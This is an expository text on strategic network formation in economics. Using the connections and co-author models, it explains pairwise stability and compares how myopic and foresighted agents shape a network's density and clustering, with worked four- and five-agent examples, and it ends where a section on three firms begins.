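# Foresighted and myopic link formation in network games: how each changes the predicted density and clustering

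## Networks built by choice: links, payoffs, density and clustering

A network is a set of agents and the links between pairs of them. The agents may be people, firms or countries. A link may be a friendship, a joint research project, a trade agreement or the habit of passing on news about jobs. Such ties matter a good deal. Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, cites work by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in which more than half of the residents surveyed in a Massachusetts town had found their jobs through social contacts.

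Strategic network formation is the branch of game theory that studies networks in which the agents at the two ends of each possible link choose whether to have it, unlike networks planned by a single designer, such as an airline's routes. Its models assign every agent a payoff (benefits minus costs) in every possible network and assume that each agent wants a high payoff for herself. They are used to find which networks could last. In the most common version, links run both ways and are either present or absent, with no differences in strength.

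In *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, Jackson and Wolinsky (1996) base their analysis on the rule that two agents must both agree to form a link, but either can cut it alone. This rule suits friendships and trading partnerships, which last only as long as both sides want them, but not citations or hyperlinks, which one author can make without the other's consent.

The usual tools of game theory work poorly when a link requires both agents' consent. Suppose that all agents simultaneously list the partners they want, and that a link forms wherever two agents name each other. If nobody names anybody, no agent can create a link by changing only her own list, so the empty network is a Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no one gains by changing only her own choice), however valuable the missing links would be. Jackson's survey concludes that a useful test has to let two agents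 move together. The standard test is pairwise stability, which a network satisfies if no agent gains by cutting one of her links and no unlinked pair would both accept a new one.

An agent's payoff can depend on the whole network, not only on her own links. Three people can all reach one another in either a chain or a triangle, but the chain has one fewer link to maintain, while the triangle connects every pair directly. For this reason, Jackson and Wolinsky let a network's value depend on its exact pattern of links. In earlier work, the game theorist Roger Myerson had considered only which people were connected, directly or indirectly.

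### The connections model

The example that the literature returns to most often is Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model. An agent benefits from everyone she can reach through the network, less so with distance, and pays only for her direct links. A friend of a friend may pass on a job offer, but less reliably than a friend would, and costs nothing to keep up with. Song and van der Schaar (2015), in *Dynamic Network Formation with Foresighted Agents*, write the payoff in a form that also lets some agents be more valuable to know than others:

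payoff of agent i = (sum of δ^(d−1) × f_j over every agent j whom i can reach) − c × (number of i's links)

Here d is the number of links on the shortest path from i to j, f_j is the value of a direct link to j, and c is the cost of a link to each of the two agents it connects. The decay factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a benefit that remains after each further link. It discounts benefits by distance, not time. An agent whom i cannot reach contributes nothing.

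In Jackson and Wolinsky's original version, every f_j equals δ, so an agent at distance d is worth δ^d. When all agents have the same value f, the two versions differ only in the units used for payoffs, and a cost of c in the formula above corresponds to cδ/f in theirs.

In an example where f = 10 for everyone, δ = 0.5 and c = 6, A is linked to B and B is linked to C. A gets 10 from B and 5 from C, minus 6 for its link, for a payoff of 9. C's payoff is also 9. B gets 10 from each neighbour, minus 12 for its two links, for a payoff of 8, so the agent who connects the other two has the lowest payoff. A and C don't form a direct link because it would raise what each gets from the other from 5 to 10, a gain of 5, but cost each of them 6.

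The chain also contains an externality, the effect of a link on agents other than the two it connects. Before B and C formed their link, A's payoff was 10 − 6 = 4. Their link raised it to 9, although she had no say in the link and bore none of its cost. In the connections model externalities are never harmful, since a new link can shorten other agents' paths but cannot lengthen them.

Other people's links can also hurt a player. In Jackson and Wolinsky's second example, the co-author model, researchers split their time among joint projects, so each new project takes time from the existing ones. Two researchers who work only with each other get a payoff of 3 each. If one of them takes on a second partner who has no other projects, her own payoff rises to 4 and her first co-author's falls to 2.

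Because of externalities, self-interested agents may build a network that is poor for the group. The efficient network is the one with the largest sum of payoffs ("strongly efficient" in the papers). Jackson and Wolinsky proved that when all agents in the connections model are alike, the efficient network has one of three shapes. If the link cost c is below (1 − δ)f, it is the complete network, in which every pair has a link, because replacing a two-step path with a direct link then benefits both agents more than it costs them. At higher costs, it is a star, in which one hub has a link to everyone else and there are no other links. A star connects everyone with as few links as possible and keeps every pair within two steps. At very high costs, the efficient network has no links.

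Efficiency depends on the total payoff, not on how it is divided. With four agents and the numbers above, the star yields a total of 54, with 12 going to the hub and 14 to each of the others. If the cost of a link rises to 12, the star is still efficient, with a total of 18, but the hub loses 6 and would rather have no links.

### Measuring density and clustering

Density is the number of links divided by the number of possible links. Among n agents there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so four agents can have at most six links. Clustering is the tendency of an agent's neighbours to be linked to each other, and there are two common ways to measure it.

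Suppose A, B and C are all linked to one another and D is linked only to C. The network has four of the six possible links, so its density is 0.67. An agent's local clustering is the share of pairs of her neighbours who are linked to each other. A's neighbours, B and C, are linked, so A's share is 1, and B's is 1 for the same reason. C has three pairs of neighbours, of which only A and B are linked, so her share is 1/3. D has one neighbour and therefore no pairs, which by the usual convention counts as 0. The average across the four agents is 7/12, or 0.58.

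The closed-triangle fraction instead divides the number of triangles by the total number of triangles and open triples, where an open triple is three agents joined by exactly two links. This network has one triangle (A, B, C) and two open triples (A, C, D and B, C, D), so the fraction is 1/3.

The table compares this network with four others on the same four agents, with total payoffs for f = 10, δ = 0.5 and c = 6. The diameter is the longest shortest path between any two agents.

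| Network | Links | Density | Average local clustering | Closed-triangle fraction | Diameter | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 49 |
| Star | 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 54 |
| Circle | 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 52 |
| Triangle with D attached | 4 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 2 | 52 |
| Complete network | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 48 |

The circle and the triangle with D attached have the same density, diameter and total payoff, but the circle has no clustering and the other network has plenty. In large networks, density and clustering can differ much more. In *Social circles*, a dataset of 4,039 Facebook users from Stanford's SNAP, only about 1 per cent of the possible links exist, but average local clustering is 0.61.

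The choice of clustering measure also matters. Average local clustering gives every agent the same weight, whereas agents with many neighbours dominate a count of triples because they are in the middle of most of them. *The structure and function of complex networks* (Newman, 2003) gives a network of film actors an average local clustering of 0.78 and a ratio based on triples of 0.20. That ratio differs from the closed-triangle fraction, so two papers can correctly report different values of "global clustering" for the same network. The ratio counts each triangle three times, once for each corner, so a closed-triangle fraction of q becomes 3q/(1 + 2q), and the 1/3 of the small example becomes 0.6.

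Diameter is a poor measure of density, though it is sometimes used as one. A small diameter is evidence that agents can reach each other in few steps, which a well-placed hub can make possible almost alone. Song and van der Schaar call diameter "an index of the entire network's density" and read the small diameters of their networks as a sign that these are dense. But a star of 100 agents has a diameter of 2 with only 99 of 4,950 possible links, a density of 0.02, and no triangles. If the same agents form two cliques of 50 (groups in which every pair is linked) joined by a single link, the network has 2,451 links, nearly 25 times as many, yet its diameter is larger, at 3. The complete network with one link removed has a diameter of 2, the same as the star.

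### Myopic and foresighted agents

Ana has moved to a new town and could make friends with Ben. Seeing him regularly would take time she values at 6, and she values his company at 5. Carla, who lives too far away to meet Ana, places the same values on Ben's company and the time it would take. Ben would welcome a friendship with either of them.

A myopic agent judges a link only by its immediate effect on her own payoff, with all other links held fixed. If Ana and Carla are myopic, each declines a link to Ben because it would give her 5 − 6 = −1, and Ben has no links. A foresighted agent also weighs the later links that her choice will lead others to form or cut. If Ana befriends Ben, Carla can befriend him too and get news and favours from Ana through him, worth, say, 4. Carla's payoff becomes 5 + 4 − 6 = 3, so she accepts. Ana then gets the same 4 from Carla and also ends up with 3. A foresighted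 Ana anticipates this and accepts a temporary loss of 1, provided that the wait is not too long.

Ana forms the link for her own eventual benefit, and she considers its effect on Carla only because that effect changes what Carla will do. Foresight can also lead Ana to refuse a link. Suppose that Ben's company is worth 8 to her at first, but that he would meet other people through her and soon have little time for her. Ana would accept the link if she were myopic, but may well refuse it if she is foresighted.

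Pairwise stability belongs on the myopic side. Mantovani, Kirchsteiger and colleagues (2011), in *Myopic or Farsighted?*, describe it as the standard concept in the field and note that its agents do not forecast how others might react. ("Farsighted" is the more usual word in this literature for what is here called foresighted.)

In a connections model with unequal agents, Song and van der Schaar compared the efficient network, which patient, foresighted agents can sustain, with simulated networks of myopic agents. The efficient network was far more clustered, and its clustering was closer to that in data from real social networks. The general claim that foresight yields denser and more clustered networks than myopia does comes from comparisons of this kind.

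If foresight works by sustaining the efficient network, the result can be only as clustered as that network. When all agents are alike and link costs are moderate, the efficient network is a star, which has no clustering. In the co-author model, the efficient arrangement for an even number of researchers is a set of separate pairs, and Jackson and Wolinsky found that the pairwise stable networks tend to have too many links. Agents who look further ahead would do better there with fewer links. Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues (2014) simulated that model with agents of limited foresight and found that they could overcome the conflict between stability and efficiency, but only when the network was small enough. In *Connections Among Farsighted Agents*, Vannetelbosch, Grandjean and Mauleon (2009) treated whether foresight changes the prediction at all as a question to be settled model by model.

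## How pairwise stability works and which networks it predicts

The test that Jackson and Wolinsky proposed concerns one link at a time. Write u_i(g) for agent i's payoff in a network g, g − ij for the same network without the link between i and j, and g + ij for the network with that link added. The network g is pairwise stable if it meets two conditions:

- Cutting: for every link ij in g, u_i(g) ≥ u_i(g − ij) and u_j(g) ≥ u_j(g − ij).
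- Adding: for every unlinked pair i and j, if u_i(g + ij) > u_i(g), then u_j(g + ij) < u_j(g).

The conditions for adding and removing links differ because only a new link needs both agents' consent. An indifferent agent accepts a link that the other agent wants. The test is myopic because it compares only networks that differ by a single link.

### Testing networks of four agents

The four-agent networks compared earlier, with f = 10, δ = 0.5 and c = 6, can illustrate pairwise stability. A direct neighbour is worth 10, an agent two steps away 5 and one three steps away 2.5.

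In the chain A–B–C–D, the two end agents get 11.5 each and the two middle agents get 13 each. Nobody wants to cut a link. A would drop to 0 without her only link, and B would drop to 9 without A or to 4 without C. C and D are in the same positions as B and A. A would like to add a link to C, which would raise her payoff to 13, but C refuses because his would fall from 13 to 12. B refuses a link to D for the same reason. But A and D, the only other unlinked pair, would both go from 11.5 to 13 by linking to each other, and one such pair is enough to make the chain pairwise unstable.

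| Network | Changes to check | Payoff before and after | Pairwise stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A and D form a link | 11.5 → 13 for both | No |
| Star | Hub cuts a link | 12 → 8 for the hub | Yes |
| | Two outer agents form a link | 14 → 13 for both | |
| Circle | An agent cuts a link | 13 → 11.5 | Yes |
| | Opposite agents form a link | 13 → 12 for both | |
| Triangle with D attached | A cuts her link to B | 13 → 14 for A | No |
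| Complete network | An agent cuts a link | 12 → 13 | No |

*Evolution of Networks* (2008), a chapter of course notes for sociology students, covers all 11 shapes that a network of four identical agents can take. At costs in this range, only the star and the circle are pairwise stable, and neither contains a triangle. So myopic agents may end up in the efficient star or in the circle, which has one more link and a slightly lower total payoff.

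### Which networks are stable at which cost

Jackson and Wolinsky's first two propositions cover any number N of identical agents. In their model, a direct neighbour is worth δ and an agent at distance two is worth δ².

Proposition 1 shows that the efficient network changes from the complete network to a star at c = δ − δ², and from a star to the empty network at c = δ + ((N − 2)/2)δ². In a connected group of m agents, each link adds 2δ − 2c to the total payoff, counting both ends, and each unlinked pair adds at most 2δ², which requires the two agents to be at distance two. Every link beyond the m − 1 needed to connect the group replaces a pair worth up to 2δ² with one worth 2δ − 2c, which is a loss once c exceeds δ − δ². Only a star avoids these extra links and keeps every unlinked pair at distance two. One large star also has a higher total payoff than two smaller ones, because each agent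 is within two steps of more people. The second threshold is the cost at which the total payoff of a star with all N agents falls to zero.

Proposition 2 says what myopic agents will form and keep:

- If c < δ − δ², only the complete network is stable. Any two unlinked agents would gain at least δ − δ² each from a link, which is more than it costs.
- If c is between δ − δ² and δ, a star is stable. Two outer agents would gain only δ − δ² from a direct link, so they do without it, and the hub gets δ from each outer agent, which covers the cost. Other networks may be stable too.
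- If c > δ, a star is not stable, because the hub loses c − δ on every link. The empty network is stable, since a first link would bring each agent δ and cost her more. In any other stable network, every linked agent has at least two links: an agent with only one brings her partner δ and nothing else, so the partner cuts her off.

Whatever a link costs, all the linked agents in a stable network belong to one connected group. If there were two groups, an agent in one would gain more from linking to someone in the other than that person's current partners gain from their links to him, because she would also gain access to those partners. The same is true for him, so both would accept the link.

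With N = 5 and δ = 0.5, the limits work out as follows.

| Link cost c | Efficient network | Pairwise stable networks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Complete (10 links) | Complete |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Star (4 links) | Star, circle (5 links) and some others |
| 0.5 to 0.5625 | Star | Empty, circle |
| 0.5625 to 0.875 | Star | Empty |
| Above 0.875 | Empty | Empty |

*Evolution of Networks* works through the case c = 0.55 with five agents. The hub of a star pays 0.55 for each of four links worth 0.5 to her, so her payoff is −0.2. Cutting one link raises it to −0.15, so the star is not stable, even though the outer agents get 0.7 each because she connects them to one another. In a circle, everyone gets 0.4. An agent who cuts a link drops to 0.3875 at the end of a chain, and one who adds a link across the circle drops to 0.1, so the circle is stable. Its total payoff is 2.0, compared with 2.6 for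 the star.

When a link costs more than 0.5625, the link that closes the circle is no longer worthwhile for the two agents it connects. Myopic agents then end up with no links, although a star would still yield a positive total payoff at costs up to 0.875.

Every agent can be worse off in the stable network, even though each could gain from a different one. With four agents and c = 0.55, only the empty network is stable, and everyone gets zero. In a chain, the end agents would get 0.325 each and the middle agents 0.15 each. Jackson shows that this happens with four agents whenever c is between δ and δ + δ²/2.

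### Too many links as well as too few

Myopic agents build too few links in these high-cost cases, but they can also build too many. In the five-agent example, the circle is stable at every cost from 0.25 to 0.5625, even though it has one more link than the efficient star.

Jackson and Wolinsky give a more elaborate example with 16 agents, δ = 0.9 and c = 1. Four agents sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a path through two other agents runs along each of its six edges. This network has 18 links and a total payoff of about 140, compared with 15 links and a payoff of 167 for a star. The tetrahedron network is still stable because cutting any link would lower the payoff of each agent it connects by at least 0.13, as their paths to many others would become longer, and adding even the most attractive missing link would lower both agents' payoffs by 0.17.

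They call such networks over-connected, which fits the linked agents but not always the whole population. With 20 agents, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.55, a circle of five agents with the other 15 isolated is pairwise stable, because linking to an isolated agent brings a benefit of 0.5, less than the link cost of 0.55. The five linked agents have one more link than they need to stay connected. But the whole network has only 5 links, against 19 in the efficient star, so its density is 0.03 rather than 0.10.

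Payments between agents can also lead myopic agents to form too many links. Jackson and Wolinsky consider three agents in a chain who bargain so that the two agents in each link gain equally from it. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.3, each end agent pays the middle one about 0.08 for connecting her to the other end, which leaves each end agent with 0.37. If the end agents link directly, the payments stop and all three agents get 0.4, so they form the link, although the total payoff falls from 1.3 to 1.2. The payments thus make the triangle the only stable network, where it would otherwise have been the chain, and clustering rises from 0 to 1 without any foresight.

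The test does favour sparse networks in one sense. In *The Expected Number of Pairwise Stable Networks*, Herings, Predtetchinski and Seel (2026) drew every agent's payoff in every network independently at random, so that links had no systematic costs or benefits. Adding a link to a network never raises the network's chance of being stable, because one dissatisfied agent can cut a link but adding one takes two willing agents. For three agents, the chance of being stable is 50/108 for the empty network, 19/108 for each network with one link, 8/108 for each with two and 4/108 for the complete network. Weighting the eight networks by these chances gives an average density of 0.29, compared with 0.5 if all eight counted equally.

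When payoffs have no pattern, the consent rule tends to produce fewer links. In the connections model, the pattern of payoffs can easily outweigh this tendency. At low link costs, for example, the complete network is the only stable one. Whether myopic agents form too few links or too many depends on the model and the cost of links.

### Sharing the gains differently

In the five-agent star with c = 0.55, the outer agents gain enough to compensate the hub. But Jackson and Wolinsky's Theorem 1 shows that, with three or more agents, no anonymous and component-balanced rule for dividing a network's total value makes an efficient network pairwise stable for every possible pattern of network values. A rule is anonymous if an agent's share depends on her position and not on who she is. It is component-balanced if, when separate groups don't affect one another, whatever a connected group produces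 stays with its members.

The proof needs only three agents. In the numbers that Jackson uses, a network with one link produces 1, a network with two links produces 13/12 and the triangle produces 1, so two links are efficient. The argument then goes as follows:

1. With one link, the two linked agents are in identical positions and must share everything they produce, so each gets 1/2.
2. In the triangle, all three are in identical positions, so each gets 1/3.
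3. With two links, the middle agent must get at least 1/2, or she will cut one of them.
4. Each end agent must get at least 1/3, or the two will link to each other.
5. These demands add up to 7/6, or 14/12, and there is only 13/12 to share.

The theorem does not determine whether the agents form too many links or too few, and either can happen in this example. If the rule gives the middle agent 1/2, the ends get 7/24 each and link to each other, which forms a triangle with one link too many. If the three share equally, each gets about 0.36. The middle agent then prefers half of what a single link produces and drops a link, which leaves one too few.

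Dropping either condition removes the conflict but has drawbacks. If every agent gets an equal share of the total, including those with no links, each agent gains when the group does, and every efficient network is stable. But productive groups must then support unconnected outsiders, and might prefer to break away. Jackson's survey also describes a rule by Bhaskar Dutta and Suresh Mutuswami that makes an efficient network stable by treating agents in similar positions differently in some networks, though not in those that are meant to form.

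Jackson also showed that a rule meeting both conditions can make an efficient network stable if a network's value depends only on its shape and some efficient network gives every linked agent at least two links. When value depends only on shape, efficiency and stability can therefore conflict only if every efficient network includes agents with just one link, like the outer agents of a star.

### Myopic agents who meet at random

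A test of stability can identify stable networks, but not how agents would reach one or which they would reach if there are several. Watts (2001), in *A Dynamic Model of Network Formation*, modeled that process. In Jackson's account of the model, agents start with no links, and in each period one pair is chosen at random. If the two aren't linked, they form a link if at least one gains and neither loses. If they are linked, either can cut the link. All these choices are myopic.

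*The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Watts, 2002) calls a sequence of such changes an improving path. A network is pairwise stable exactly when no improving path leads out of it. Some improving paths never reach a pairwise stable network. In one of the paper's examples, four agents trade goods, and each gains from having more people in her trading network but pays for her own links. The table gives their payoffs as the network cycles.

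| Links | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 and 3 form a link |
| 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 13 | 3 cuts her link to 4 |
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 2 cuts her link to 3 |
| 1–2 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 and 4 form a link, and the cycle restarts |

No network in this example is pairwise stable, even though every step benefits the agents who take it. Agent 2 gains 1 by linking to agent 3, but 3 then drops its link to 4, which leaves 2 worse off than before she linked. Because she is myopic, she makes the same choice the next time round. Jackson and Watts proved that cycles cannot occur if every network can be given a score such that agents make a change exactly when it raises the score. When agents share the total payoff equally, that total is such a score.

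In the connections model, the meeting process rarely produces the efficient star, even at costs where the star is stable. In the earlier four-agent example, both the star and the circle are stable. After A and B have linked, five other pairs could meet. If C and D meet, they link, which rules out a star. Each of the other four pairs would link a newcomer to A or B, forming a three-agent chain. When B is in the middle of the chain, the last agent, D, completes the star if she meets B first. If she meets either end agent first, she lengthens the chain, and its two ends later link to form a circle. The chance of a star is therefore 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15, or 27 per cent, and the chance of the circle, which is denser, is 73 per cent.

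For a star to form, every newcomer has to meet the hub before meeting anyone else. The same calculation gives a chance of 1 in 21 for five agents, about 1 in 160 for six and about 3 in 10 million for ten. Watts proved that this chance goes to zero as the population grows, for any cost between δ − δ² and δ. At costs above δ, no pair will form the first link, so the network stays empty.

Jackson and Watts removed the dependence on the starting point by adding mistakes. With a small probability, a pair does the opposite of what it intended, so every network can be reached from every other and the long-run frequencies no longer depend on where the agents began. In the four-agent case, according to *Evolution of Networks*, the agents are in the circle about 82 per cent of the time and in the star 12 per cent when the mistake rate is 1 per cent. At a rate of one in a million, the figures are 88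 and 12 per cent. Mistakes do not make up for a lack of foresight, because Jackson and Watts found that in some cases the process favours inefficient networks even though efficient ones are stable.

Song and van der Schaar built their model of foresighted agents on Watts's random meetings, so Watts's process is the natural myopic benchmark for it.

### What the concept leaves out, and why it remains the default

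Pairwise stability does not account for several things that agents might do. An agent may lose by cutting any one of her links but gain by cutting three at once. Two agents may want a link only if they can drop others at the same time. A larger group may be able to rearrange its links so that all its members gain. Any change may also lead others to change their links, and models of foresight address this last omission.

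Letting larger groups act is a different remedy from foresight. Under strong stability, which Jackson's survey also covers, a network is unstable if any group can rearrange its own links so that some members gain and none loses. The four agents in the empty network at c = 0.55 could then form a chain together. But they would still judge the chain as though nobody would react, even though its middle agents would want to cut their links to the agents at the ends. Strong stability is also so demanding that often no network satisfies it.

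Jackson and Wolinsky deliberately chose a weak stability concept. If no efficient network is stable under a weak definition, none is stable under a stricter one, so the weak concept makes Theorem 1 stronger. However, a great many networks may be pairwise stable. In Herings and colleagues' random model, the expected number of stable networks grows without limit as agents are added, even though their share of all networks shrinks. For ten agents, the expected number is in the millions, out of about 35 trillion possible networks. Jackson therefore treats pairwise stability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a network to last.

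Pairwise stability is still the usual starting point. Herings and colleagues call it the most influential solution concept in the economics of network formation, and *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* (2026) applies it to networks in which agents are divided into groups and each agent is linked to everyone outside their own group and no one inside it. A star is the simplest case, with the hub as a group of one. Such a network is stable if links cost enough to deter new ones within groups, but not so much that agents cut their links to other groups. Deriving results like this requires only specifying payoffs for each network and checking links one at a time. Modelling link formation as a full game would also require specifying who proposes to whom, in what order and when the game ends, and Jackson warns that these details often change the outcome.

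Myopia can also be defended as a description of behaviour. The number of possible networks rises from 64 with four agents to the 35 trillion just mentioned with ten. König, Battiston and Schweitzer (2008), in *Modeling Evolving Innovation Networks*, argue that with more than about 100 firms, it is not feasible to work out the best set of partners while allowing for everyone's strategic responses. *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (2025), which uses a myopic meeting process for large networks, gives the same reason for caution about perfect foresight. Jackson thinks myopic concepts are reasonable where agents can't forecast how others will react, as in large networks, and that foresight matters more where the agents are few and know each other well.

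## Two reasons myopic agents leave worthwhile links unformed

Myopic agents fail to form two kinds of worthwhile links. The first kind lowers both agents' payoffs before raising them. The second raises the total payoff but benefits only one of the two agents. The absence of each kind affects density and clustering differently.

### A loss before the gain

Suppose five identical agents have no links. In Jackson and Wolinsky's version of the connections model, with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.55, a first link gives each of the two agents it connects a benefit of 0.5 at a cost of 0.55. Myopic agents therefore refuse it and stay at a payoff of zero. A circle linking all five would give each agent a net payoff of 0.4, and it is pairwise stable at this cost, so even myopic agents would keep it if they had it.

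The table follows the agents' payoffs as they build the circle one link at a time.

| Link added | A | B | C | D | E | Who loses by agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| A–B | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A and B |
| B–C | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | B |
| C–D | 0.325 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0 | C |
| D–E | 0.3875 | 0.275 | 0.4 | 0.275 | 0.3875 | D |
| E–A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Nobody |

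Every loss is 0.05 because linking to an agent with no other links yields a benefit of 0.5 at a link cost of 0.55. Each of the five agents forms a first link once, so someone has to accept this loss five times. The order in which links form changes only who bears the losses. If A–B and C–D form first, four agents lose 0.05 each, B and C then both gain by linking, and whoever links to E bears the last loss.

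Giving the agents their first link would therefore not be enough. B would still refuse to link with C, and A and B would each gain 0.05 by cutting the link they had been given.

B loses the most at first. If one link forms per period, she has lost 0.15 in total after two periods. She recovers this loss in the third period and is ahead from the fourth onwards, so a foresighted B who isn't too impatient has good reason to accept both links. Song and van der Schaar expect foresight to matter in networks largely for this reason.

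*Non-myopic formation of circle networks* (Watts, 2002) proves that agents who are not myopic can form a circle when they start unconnected, a first link costs more than it brings, and indirect links are valuable.

It may not form, however, because the empty network remains an equilibrium if everyone expects to be refused, no matter how far ahead the agents look. Foresight also gives agents a reason to let others go first. Once A and B have linked, each would prefer that C link to the other, because the agent in the middle gets −0.10 and the one at the end gets 0.20. Over the first four periods in the table, B collects 0.275 in total, less than any other agent, although all five end up with the same payoff.

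This kind of foresight does not lead to the efficient star either. The star's hub gets −0.2 in every period, and no later link makes up for that loss.

The last link in the table looks fragile, because A and E gain only 0.0125 each from it, while B and D gain 0.125 each and bear none of its cost. But that small margin depends on how much distant agents are worth. Jackson and Wolinsky also describe a truncated version of the model, in which an agent benefits only from people within a certain distance. If the limit is two links, she benefits only from her friends and their friends. The five losses of 0.05 don't change, and each agent in the circle still gets 0.4, but the two ends of a five-agent chain now get only 0.20 each, so closing the circle doubles their payoffs. In this version, the circle is pairwise stable at every cost from 0.5 to 0.75, and its payoff reaches zero at 0.75.

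For these five agents, going from no links to a circle raises density from 0 to 0.5, which is higher than the efficient star's 0.4. Clustering stays at zero, and foresight gives the agents no reason to change that, because any further link would close a triangle but leave the two agents who formed it worse off. The effect on density shrinks as circles get larger, because a circle of n agents has a density of 2/(n − 1), which is 0.33 for seven agents.

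### A gain for only one of the two

Two identical agents with a friend in common either both gain or both lose from a direct link, unless the link also brings one of them closer to other people. When some agents are more valuable to know than others, one agent may gain from the link while the other loses.

In one example, two agents are at distance two, with δ = 0.6 and c = 5. One is worth 16 to anyone who links to her, and the other is worth 10. Song and van der Schaar use these numbers, along with a third type of agent, in their simulated network of 1,000 agents. The less valuable agent already gets 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 through the common friend. A direct link would raise that to 16, a gain of 6.4 for a cost of 5, so her net gain would be 1.4. The more valuable agent would get 10 instead of 6 and also pay 5, for a net loss of 1. She therefore refuses the link, even though it would give the two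 of them a combined net gain of 0.4.

What an agent gains depends on the other agent's value, not on her own:

| Values of the two agents | Change for each | Sum | Do myopic agents link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | +1.4 and +1.4 | +2.8 | Yes |
| 16 and 10 | −1 and +1.4 | +0.4 | No |
| 10 and 10 | −1 and −1 | −2 | No |

More generally, this kind of refusal prevents a worthwhile link when c is above (1 − δ) times the lower of the two values but below (1 − δ) times their average. In this example, that range is 4 to 5.2. Below 4, both agents want the link, and above 5.2, it isn't worth its total cost. If the two values are equal, there is no such range.

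Song and van der Schaar proved that when there are two types of agent and the cost lies in this range, the efficient network contains every link except those between two low-value agents. An example with four agents shows how far myopic agents fall short of this network. Let P and Q be worth 16 each, and R and S 10 each. If we treat networks that differ only by swapping P with Q or R with S as the same, only three networks are pairwise stable, and the efficient one is not among them.

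| Network | Links | Density | Average local clustering | Total payoff | Pairwise stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with P as the hub | 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 97.2 | Yes |
| Circle P–Q–S–R | 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 95.2 | Yes |
| Triangle P, Q, R with S linked to R | 4 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 95.2 | Yes |
| All links except R–S | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 98.0 | No |

The star lacks only two of the efficient network's links, the one from Q to R and the one from Q to S. Each would add 0.4 to the total payoff, but Q refuses both. Starting from the efficient network would not help, because P or Q would gain 1 by dropping a link to R or S.

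These missing links affect clustering as well as density. Two agents at distance two share a neighbour, so a link between them always closes a triangle. Adding Q's two links to the star creates two triangles and raises average local clustering from 0 to 0.83. The total payoff rises by less than 1 per cent, so a small change in what agents will accept can have a large effect on clustering.

Myopic agents sometimes form triangles here. In the third network of the table, P and Q both keep their links to R because she is also their route to S. But none of the stable networks is as dense or as clustered as the efficient one.

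One-sided losses also occur among the five identical agents. When C joins B, B loses 0.05 and C gains 0.20. B's loss ends when more links form, but Q would be 1 worse off for as long as she kept her link to R.

### What payments can solve, and what foresight can

If agents can pay each other, R can overcome Q's refusal by paying Q to form the link. R gains 1.4 from the link and Q loses 1, so a payment of 1.2 per period would leave each of them 0.2 better off, and neither has to look ahead to see this. Firms can pay for a partnership, but Jackson and Wolinsky suggest that the model without payments best fits social networks, where people by convention don't pay for friendship.

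Payments between the two ends of a link help less when the five agents start with no links, because payments can't get the first link formed. A and B both lose from that link, so neither has a gain to share with the other. Once it exists, every later link in the table gives its two ends a positive total gain, so a payment can make both willing to form it. For example, C could easily compensate B out of her gain of 0.20.

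Who can pay whom also matters. Bloch and Jackson's *The formation of networks with transfers among players* compares games in which agents can pay only those they are linked to and games in which they can also subsidise other agents' links. The games also differ in whether a payment can depend on the whole resulting network and whether agents can pay others not to form a link.

The five-agent circle shows how subsidies from agents outside a link can make it worth forming. If the link cost rises to 0.6, closing the circle lowers the payoffs of A and E from 0.3375 to 0.3 each, so no payment between those two can make the link attractive to both. But the payoffs of B and D would rise from 0.175 to 0.3 each. If B and D each contributed 0.05 to the link between A and E, all four would gain. Alternatively, if payments could depend on the whole network, C, D and E could promise to compensate A and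 B for their first link once the circle was complete.

Foresight solves a different set of problems. It can lead A and B to form their first link without any payment, because the later links make up for the loss on the first. It does not by itself change Q's decision, because she loses 1 in every period however far ahead she looks. She gets 23 in the star with P as the hub and would get 21 in the efficient network. If she refuses, no other agent has an immediate reason to react, because the star is pairwise stable.

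Q has a reason to accept only if refusing would lead others to treat her differently. In Song and van der Schaar's model, the others punish a refusal by temporarily cutting their links to her. Q then compares 21 with the zero she would get while isolated, rather than with 23, and accepts if she is patient.

Such consequences can arise even when no agent intends to punish another. At a link cost of 0.6, a myopic agent in the five-agent circle would cut one of her links, because her payoff would rise from 0.3 to 0.3375. Suppose A drops her link to E. A is now at the end of a chain, and B's link to A costs B 0.6 but brings her only 0.5. If B is myopic, she drops A, which raises B's payoff from 0.175 to 0.275 and leaves A with no links and a payoff of 0. A foresighted A would anticipate this and keep her link to E, although the circle is not pairwise stable at that cost.

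## Foresight as reasoning along chains of link changes

Foresighted agents accept a loss on the first links of a circle because they compare what they have now with what they will have once the circle is complete. John Harsanyi argued more generally in 1974 that moving to an unstable outcome can still be worthwhile if that outcome soon leads to a better one.

A farsighted improving path is a sequence of networks in which each network differs from the previous one by a single link, and the agents who make each change prefer the final network to the one they are changing. The rules of consent are the same as in pairwise stability, so one of the two agents who add a link may be indifferent.

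The steps that build the five-agent circle at a link cost of 0.55 form such a path. B accepts her loss on the link to C because she compares her current payoff of −0.05 with the 0.4 she will get in the circle. No such path leads from the empty network to the efficient star, because the hub would rather have no links. At a link cost of 0.6, the circle is also out of reach, even though everyone prefers it to having no links. The two agents who would have to close it refuse because they get more at the ends of the chain than they would in the circle.

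### Three firms and eight networks

To predict networks from such paths, one lists every possible network with its payoffs, works out which others can be reached from each, and then identifies which sets of networks are stable.

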